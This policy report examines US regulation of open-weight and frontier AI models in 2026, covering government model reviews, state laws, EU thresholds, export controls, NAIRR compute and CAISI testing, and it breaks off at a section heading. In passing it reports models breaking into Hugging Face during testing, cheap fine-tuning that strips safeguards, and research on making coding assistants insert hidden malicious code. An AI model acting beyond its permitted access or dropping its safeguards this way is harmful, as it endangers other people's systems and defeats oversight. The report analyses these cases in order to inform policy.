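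An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after David Sacks and other technology figures called him (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The signed order requires no licence or permit.

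The National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' hacking ability for the programme, using benchmarks that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as classified. The threshold for coverage is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company may therefore not know whether its next model is covered until the NSA's director decides.

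### An exemption known from unnamed sources

On 4 August, officials went through the detailed framework with companies at a closed White House meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day and based on several unnamed sources, reported that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

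Three unnamed people described the same exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Bloomberg also reported it, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Three newsrooms have now reported the exemption, although their sources may have learned of it at the same meeting. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on the record, more generally, that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

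The exemption may not have lasted. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the programme. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether the exemption still applied.

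Even the industry was unsure of basic points. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September listed open questions, including who would review the models and how officials defined a frontier model. Smaller developers knew less, because the companies that missed the August meeting had not seen the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those companies were unhappy about this.

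### The campaign for open weights

The August meeting came eleven days after Microsoft published its open letter defending open weights. The first version had 25 signatories. A later version has about 270, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Many signatories would sell more if more businesses downloaded models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Dell and Lenovo build servers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for customers. Replit and ServiceNow would benefit from cheaper models to put in their applications. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, and already had access to a powerful closed model through Glasswing. OpenAI and Google could sign without giving up much, since the letter is addressed to policymakers and does not call on any developer to publish anything.

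The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can respond to the first serious harm, but by the time a model with published weights causes a demonstrated harm, it is too late to prevent the release. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, and ask lawmakers to address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower measures.

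Anthropic did not sign the letter, though Amodei had also opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models. But he wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models, so Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for him.

After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit Chinese models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, publicly accused Moonshot of acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips illegally and distilling American models.

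Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several other measures that officials had considered. One was a 2025 plan to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

The timing suggests the letter helped win the exemption, but officials may have wanted it anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

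### For and against the exemption

The programme relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to join, so including open models would mostly delay American ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Officials can also test any open model after its release without asking the developer.

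The exemption may not change much for now. American open models are probably too weak to count as state-of-the-art, in which case the programme would exclude them anyway. The exemption would then mainly reassure developers who cannot see the classified threshold.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that open-weight models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That is probably true for a clinic that runs its own dictation model, but the review is meant to assess what a model could help attackers do to other people's systems.

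The main objection to the exemption is that the government tests closed models, which developers can correct after release, but not open models, which nobody can recall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a review would catch half of all dangerous models. If releasing a dangerous open model causes a loss of 1,000, the review prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50. If the developer of a dangerous closed model can cut off access in time to limit the loss to 100, the same review prevents an average loss of only 5.

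Reviewing the closed model is as useful as reviewing the open one only if the open model is one-tenth as likely to be dangerous. That may have been true of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested extensively and was weaker than the best closed models, but it would not be true of an open model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, raised a different objection, telling Axios that the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies. This seems less serious, because those companies would not have joined the programme anyway.

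As a compromise, the White House could amend the reported wording to drop "closed-source" from the definition of a covered model but keep the promise not to restrict open models after release. Developers of the strongest open models would then get a review while they could still decide against release, and users of published models would face no new restrictions. The review would still be voluntary.

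A separate agreement may already cover some developers of open models. On 3 December, six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At least three of the six, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have published the weights of some models. An auditor could examine their future open models before release even if the August framework exempts those models.

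### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans introduced a bill on 27 August to help American open models more directly. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps businesses from using American open models, work with the companies that make them and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad.

The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries. The risks it would examine include leaks of personal data, censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

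Evans's summary doesn't mention money for computing power, a ban on Chinese models or safety tests for American ones. *GT Voice*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, but it is partly right. A model that could help someone make a weapon is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based, so the department should assess the strongest American open models for the same risks.

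The definition of an American model could also cause problems. A model qualifies only if US persons developed it and made it available. Mistral's models would presumably not qualify, although France is an ally. It is less clear how the department would treat a model like Cursor's Composer 2, if Cursor published it, because Cursor is an American company but trained it starting from a Chinese model.

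A draft of the bill was before the House in June, when Chilson (2026) of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, cited it in testimony. A subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The White House has not set out a full policy of its own on open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them, but the 24-page national security technology strategy it published in August 2026 does not mention them, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The White House is still due to publish a separate plan for AI.

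### Duties an open developer can meet

A developer loses control of an open model once it publishes the weights, so it can meet legal duties that apply before release but few that apply afterwards.

| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release and publish a safety plan | Can comply | Can comply |
| Protect the weights from theft | Can comply | Can comply until publication |
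| Report incidents | Can look for them in its own records | Can report only what others tell it or what happens on its own servers |
| Repair the model | Can replace every copy | Can offer a new version |
| Suspend or shut down the model | Can comply | Can comply only for copies it hosts |

Open developers can meet most of the duties in California's frontier law. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The security provision applies to unreleased weights, so publishing weights does not violate it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

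The developer of an open model can comply with both reporting rules and still report very little, because it will not discover most of what happens to its model. The states would learn more if hosting companies also had to report. This would be feasible for a model as large as K3, which few organisations can run, but not for one that runs on a laptop.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace all three state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. A developer of open models could do all of this at least until the day it releases a model.

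The AI Kill Switch Act would be much harder to comply with. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), firms would also need the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems.

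If that duty applied to every copy of a model, it would effectively ban any firm the bill covers from publishing weights. If it applied only to copies the firm controls, an open developer could comply during training and tests, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but an order would not affect copies that others had downloaded. Congress may have good reasons to choose either rule, but it should choose openly, because a ban on open frontier models would be a major decision to make through a technical requirement.

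### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's AI Act takes an intermediate approach. It excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their models pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

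Some strong open models fall below the threshold. A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply the number of weights a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. K3 has almost three times as many weights as K2 and may well be above the threshold.

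People who alter a model are even less likely to have duties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that only significant modifications make someone responsible as a provider, whereas removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. The Commission generally counts a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Training Kimi K2 on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing requests would use less than a millionth.

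Gomes notes that closed models share this weakness. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect or delete a customer's altered model on its servers, and nobody can do that with a private copy of an open model.

Gomes writes that the EU's revised product liability rules can also make a business that deploys a modified model liable for the harm it causes. This gives a hospital or software company a good reason to check what it has downloaded, but it will do little to deter a criminal.

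### Where export controls still work

American export rules generally do not apply to technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction, because it counts as published. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it applied the first controls on model weights only to closed models. The Trump administration abandoned those controls that May. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

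The government has the most power before a model's weights are published. Its order against Fable 5 showed that the Commerce Department can restrict a single model by letter. A similar letter to a developer about to publish weights would in effect forbid the release, since foreigners could download them at once. The developer might well sue. In cases about encryption in the 1990s, American courts treated source code as protected speech, but they have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read.

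Once a model has been published, restricting chips is probably the best remaining way to control its use. Serving K3 to many users or training it further takes a lot of advanced hardware, and the government can restrict the sale and rental of that hardware. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

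Enforcement has been inconsistent. Gomes cites one smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of almost 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba, although none had shipped by then. Bloomberg reports that Moonshot has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. The government had approved chip sales to Moonshot's supplier shortly before it accused Moonshot of obtaining chips illegally.

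Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, would do less to restrict the use of its published models. The list mainly restricts what companies can send to the developer, and a hospital that downloads Moonshot's K3 doesn't have to send Moonshot anything. Rules on technology supply chains would work better because they can forbid American businesses to use a foreign product. But they would be hard to enforce against a model hidden inside an American company's software, and criminals would ignore them.

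Lawmakers are also trying to stop foreign companies from copying closed models. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a proposal to identify the copiers and consider sanctions against them. In August, senators from both parties introduced a bill with a similar aim, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). Such laws might slow development of the next Chinese model but would not affect weights that are already public.

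Gomes would go further and build controls into chips that could log large training runs and verify that users follow the rules. This is the only proposal here that might apply to private copies of a large model. But replacing the chips already in use would take many years, and a government could use such a system to watch people who had done nothing wrong.

### Many rules and many copies

Differences between state laws are especially difficult for open developers. A company that hosts its model can switch off a feature only for users in one state. Once a developer publishes weights, people everywhere can download the same file, so the developer has to comply with the strictest state's law before releasing the model anywhere. In 2024 Meta tried another solution with Llama 3.2, whose licence did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that could interpret images.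 Such a licence can deter a cautious user, such as a hospital, but people can still bring the file into the country.

Representative Erin Houchin warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft she supported would override state laws on how developers build models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Her warning is a reasonable forecast, but it somewhat exaggerates the current situation, because the California and New York laws impose similar requirements and apply their main duties only to large developers.

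A single federal rule may now be further away, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws less strict than the federal one. That would set a national minimum, but open developers would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

Altered copies create a separate problem, because several parties must each apply a repair before it protects the end customer. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in an open model, 60% of the companies that sell adapted versions rebuild them on the repaired model, and 60% of their customers install the update. Only 36% of the customers using adapted versions are then protected. If another company has compressed each adapted version to run on smaller machines, and 60% of those companies also update, the share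 falls to about 22%. A host can usually repair a closed model for all its customers on the same day.

Gomes notes that Hugging Face users increasingly publish altered models as well as download existing ones. The platform could warn people when an adapted model is based on one with a known flaw. But programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run small models on their own computers, where neither Hugging Face nor the developer can see which version they use. A clinic that bought its dictation software from a local contractor may not know which model it uses, so it would have to rely on the contractor to notice any fix.

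## The National AI Research Resource: compute for those outside the big firms

Few university laboratories own the 64 linked AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the federal government's main attempt to lend researchers the computers they lack. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF pools supercomputer time, cloud credits, datasets, models and technical help from 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits and OpenAI up to $1.25 million in access to its models. Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

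Researchers apply for computing time with a request of up to three pages, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The request should estimate the *GPU-hours* needed, which is the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they run. If it arrives by the 15th of a month, the NAIRR Pilot usually decides by the end of the next month. If too many people want one machine, the Pilot moves projects to another. Beginners can request a smaller, capped amount, and the NAIRR Pilot (2025) promised them an answer within two weeks. Teachers can also apply for computing time for their classes.

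The first 35 projects got computing time in May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By September 2026 NSF had supported more than 800 projects. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on the grants blog Granted AI, puts the pooled capacity at about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is roughly equal to 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed, or about four chips per project. The comparison is loose because supercomputer owners count operations at different levels of numerical precision.

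### A programme without a law

No statute establishes NAIRR, so a later NSF director could wind it down, although Government Executive (2026) described it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. The pilot grew out of an executive order by President Biden and kept running after President Trump revoked the order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre will build a single website for applicants, support users and turn the pilot into a lasting service.

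The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June, and senators from both parties sponsor a companion bill. By mid-September the House had not voted on it or on any of the committee's other AI bills, Saxena reported. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November that Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the House version, still hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. With support from both parties, sponsors could probably revive the bill next year.

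Funding is a bigger uncertainty. The federal task force that designed NAIRR asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. NSF spends about $700 million a year on all its AI work, including NAIRR, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). The president's 2027 request would cut NSF's total budget by 54.7%, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*, but NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still includes $655 million for AI. Under that budget, researchers could still apply to use AI chips, but there would be fewer grants to pay the people who use them.

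Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026 and may do so again. Current federal funding runs out after 11 December, and negotiators are discussing a stopgap of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

NSF is also asking universities, states, companies and charities to supply more of the chips. It plans up to ten regional hubs under a $100 million programme, each receiving $4 million to $12 million over five years, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). The grants pay for coordination and training, while the partners provide the computers. In an NSF release, White House science director Michael Kratsios said the partners would reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone.

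### The Genesis Mission and Ai2

The Energy Department's plans make that claim hard to accept. In October 2025 the department announced that its Argonne laboratory would get Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The White House has also requested $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. A federal programme can buy computing power on a large scale when the administration wants it to.

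These machines support the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Energy Department leads it and is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. NSF contributes automated experiments and very large scientific datasets. Neither Genesis nor NAIRR aims to build a competitor to ChatGPT. The government chooses the main goals of Genesis, while NAIRR applicants propose their own questions. The San Diego centre's deputy director told Bruch that NAIRR would let the wider research community take part in the same effort.

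A third project, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, comes closer. NSF is giving it $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to build open models for science. Ai2 publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights, so other researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from.

### Studying, training and competing

People use "public compute" to mean three activities that need very different amounts of computing power. Studying existing models needs the least. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another project, at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Doctoral students at the University of Utah are testing how reliable models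 remain after compression, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Their results could matter to a medical clinic that can only afford to run a small dictation model.

Much of this work depends on open weights, because researchers who get credits for a closed model can rarely examine its internal workings. The best open models are often Chinese, so American public compute can end up supporting research on them. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, noted in 2025 that researchers had largely used Alibaba's Qwen models to study the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning systems.

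Training a modest model for one purpose takes more computing, but NAIRR can still provide enough. One NAIRR team is training a model on 134 million captioned images to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases. Another is building one that helps doctors plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A large AI company might never consider either model worth building.

The third activity is competing at the frontier, and the ATOM Project argues that the United States needs several laboratories that can do it with open models. It asks for multiple clusters of at least 10,000 H100-class chips each, and warns that dividing the money among many small projects would not produce a leading model. This is because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, which 10,000 chips can do in one building but mostly can't do when scattered over fifty campuses. NAIRR spreads its computing widely,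 which suits the first two activities but rules out the third.

### What 10,000 chips can train

The campaign's figure is easy to check. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster's 10,000 H100s can perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

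| Computing | Operations |
|---|---|
| 136 H100s that NSF added to a San Diego supercomputer, for 90 days | 4 × 10²³ |
| A donation to NAIRR of one million H100-hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4, 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |

One such cluster could therefore have trained GPT-4 in about two months, but would have needed nearly four years to train Grok 4. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used even more compute. But Moonshot trained Kimi K2, one of the strongest open models of its time, with about a tenth of the compute the cluster could provide in 90 days. The ATOM Project's request looks about right for competing with Chinese open models, but much too small for catching up with the leading closed ones.

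The final training run is also only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final runs. A laboratory with one cluster has to use the same chips for this work and for the final run.

NAIRR operates at a much smaller scale. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park donated the million H100-hours in the table, which the cluster would use up in just over four days. NSF awarded $5.3 million for the San Diego expansion described in ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. The expansion's 136 chips would need 18 years to match the cluster's 90 days of computing.

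At that award's price of about $39,000 a chip, 10,000 chips would cost $390 million before electricity and staff. That is more than half of what NSF spends on AI in a year, and the ATOM Project calls for several clusters. The $152 million for Ai2's project would buy about 3,900 chips if all of it went to chips, with nothing left for staff. Newer chips would reduce the number needed without changing the conclusion much. Nvidia rates its B200 at a little over twice the H100's speed, so about 4,400 B200s would be enough.

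Solstice is much larger. If its chips are as fast as the B200, it could perform in about two months as many operations as it took to train Grok 4. So the federal government will have enough computing power to train a large open model, but has reserved it for other work.

### Why companies give models away

For now, American open models come mostly from companies that make their money on something else. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and sells the chips they run on. A customer who pays nothing for the model has more to spend on computing, and a hospital that would never train its own model may still buy chips to run a free one. In early December, Amazon released its first open-weight model and Nvidia said it would expand Nemotron, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which cites CNBC. Amazon can earn money by hosting the model,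 although anyone else can too.

Traffic on the routing service OpenRouter shows why cheap models can suit a company that sells chips. Between January and mid-November 2026, the number of paid tokens rose 44-fold while their average price fell by 83%, so spending rose only 7.6-fold. Chips had to process every token, however little the model's developer earned from it. But the figures cover closed models as well as open ones, and more efficient software reduces the number of chips needed per token. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint expects open models to bring work to their publishers' clouds and hardware, but calls lasting revenue uncertain.

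Meta and OpenAI have less obvious reasons to release open models. In August 2025 the ATOM Project compared Meta to a single American runner racing five Chinese ones. Eight months later Meta kept its new flagship model closed, and its only open-weight release since then is the smaller Muse Glimmer. OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025, so a university that had planned its research around OpenAI's open models would have waited six years for a new one.

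The supply of small models is more reliable because many developers publish them. In November 2025 the ATOM Project listed about a dozen American developers with notable recent releases, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Stanford University. Most of the models were fairly small, and some had licences that restricted their use.

Near the frontier, the country depends for free models on a few companies, each of which can stop releasing them when a model becomes valuable enough to sell. Amazon has a particular reason to hold back, because an excellent free model would compete with Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. Nvidia's interest in free models seems the most durable, but it could weaken if customers began to run them on other companies' chips. Public funding would be most useful here, because Ai2 has promised openness as a condition of its project and not as a way to sell something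 else, although Nvidia provides half the project's money.

### Does public compute let new firms compete?

NSF says the next phase of NAIRR should help startups and small businesses take part in a competitive AI market. In the FedScoop article, Senator Cory Booker made the more modest claim that the CREATE AI Act would keep a few large companies from being the only ones to shape AI research. The evidence for Booker's claim is much stronger, because researchers on eight hundred projects have studied questions without needing companies' approval. Several of these projects exposed weaknesses in the kinds of AI that companies sell.

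Public compute could help a new competitor by reducing how much money it would lose if it failed. In the earlier example, where an entrant has $100 million of sunk costs, the leader could charge each customer $10 a month above cost without attracting a competitor. At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, Voltage Park's entire donation is worth $2 million. If the entrant received all of it, the leader could still charge $9.80 above cost. If the government instead paid for the whole 90-day run on 10,000 chips, worth about $43 million at the same rental price, the leader could charge only about $5.70 above cost.

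A subsidy on that scale would matter, but NAIRR offers nothing like it to one company. Even with one, the entrant would still have to find customers and pay for its next model. NAIRR is more likely to create competition in smaller markets, such as software for farmers or radiotherapy departments, where an adapted open model is good enough. It also trains people. It reached 6,000 students in its first two years, and some of them will start companies or give established ones more people to hire.

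Private spending is far larger than all of this. OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, enough to fund NSF's AI work for more than 350 years. This gap is a strong reason to doubt that NAIRR will change the frontier. It matters less for the studies of existing models, since a team can find a flaw in a coding assistant without outspending the company that sells it.

Critics can also object that public compute strengthens the companies it is supposed to balance. Federal money bought Nvidia chips for San Diego, and students who learn on donated Nvidia and Microsoft systems will probably ask their employers for the same ones. The credits may also cost the donors less than their stated value, particularly if the machines would otherwise be idle. But some NAIRR partners, such as Cerebras and SambaNova, design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. The operations centre could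 promote competition by helping users move their software between suppliers.

### More developers who can publish

More training capacity also means more developers who can release a model that cannot be recalled. In the earlier example of ten companies that might each misjudge a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would publish it was 65%. Adding five publicly funded laboratories would raise that to 79%. The ATOM Project's clusters are large enough for this to matter, since each could train a model past the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, in about 29 days.

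NAIRR's current awards are too small to train a model of that kind. Someone could misuse an award to strip the safeguards from an existing model, which takes far less computing. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 34 GPU-hours. But an attacker could rent that much computing time for about $70 without first describing the project to a federal programme, so NAIRR adds very little to the danger.

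If Congress pays for larger clusters, it will have a kind of control that it lacks over private developers of open models. It could require any laboratory that uses the clusters to test its model as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by training it for misuse, and to show the results to outside reviewers before publishing the weights. The government could set these terms without a new law covering every other developer.

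## CAISI: tests shared between firms and government

How well a rule that laboratories must test their models before publishing them works depends on the quality of the tests. To test whether a model could break into a hospital's network, testers need a realistic copy of that network, software that runs the model and records what it does, and machines sealed well enough to contain it. They also need staff who can tell a real break-in from a lucky guess. For biology, they need questions that specialists have written and checked.

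A single firm will usually spend too little on all this. Suppose a realistic hospital network costs $5 million to build and would be worth $1 million to each of eight developers. No developer would build it alone, although together they would gain $8 million from it. Each might instead build a cruder network for $900,000, and together they would spend $7.2 million on eight tests whose results nobody could compare. A developer also has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might delay its product.

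University researchers get credit for publishing a new test, but much less for maintaining it over the next five years. Few of them have secure facilities or access to unreleased models.

### A small office with a long list of tasks

CAISI is the federal government's main attempt to provide such tests outside the classified world. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by renaming the Biden-era AI Safety Institute. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order.

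According to NIST's page for the renamed office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI writes voluntary guidelines, tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and examines foreign models for weaknesses and backdoors. It has assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in.

CAISI also has the task of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. This is in tension with its testing role, because an office that promotes American AI will have trouble persuading foreigners that its comparisons with Chinese models are neutral, even when they are.

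CAISI tests American companies' models only by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A strategy of backing a few leading firms would rely on most of these companies. The agreements don't provide testing for small developers of open models.

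FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI had $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, and a tenth of what Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's members in free use of one model.

CAISI also struggles to find staff. White House science director Michael Kratsios told Congress that qualified testers can easily earn more in industry, and that he wanted them to come to the government for "tours of duty". But in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them, so excluding those people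 would leave the government with few candidates. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director has run CAISI since.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its results. In November, two unnamed former officials said CAISI staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring CAISI more money. Both could happen. Meanwhile, unpublished test results can't help a hospital choose between two models.

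### What Congress might change

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would give CAISI a legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. FedScoop reported that the bill would also have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a testbed programme in which public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. Such a programme could help the small developers whom the current agreements leave out.

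The draft was then split into 11 bills. The one for CAISI, H.R. 9363, passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June with much less money, $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. The committee recorded that it added a task to the bill, assessing how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. The bill only authorises the $20 million a year, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

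According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the bill would keep evaluations voluntary and confidential, and would shield what firms share from public disclosure and from use by regulators. Firms would probably share more on those terms, since regulators could not use an embarrassing result as evidence for a fine. But if CAISI found a model dangerous and the developer released it anyway, the public might never learn of the finding.

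In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces into one bill for a December vote, Saxena reported. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate at a conference on 1 December both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

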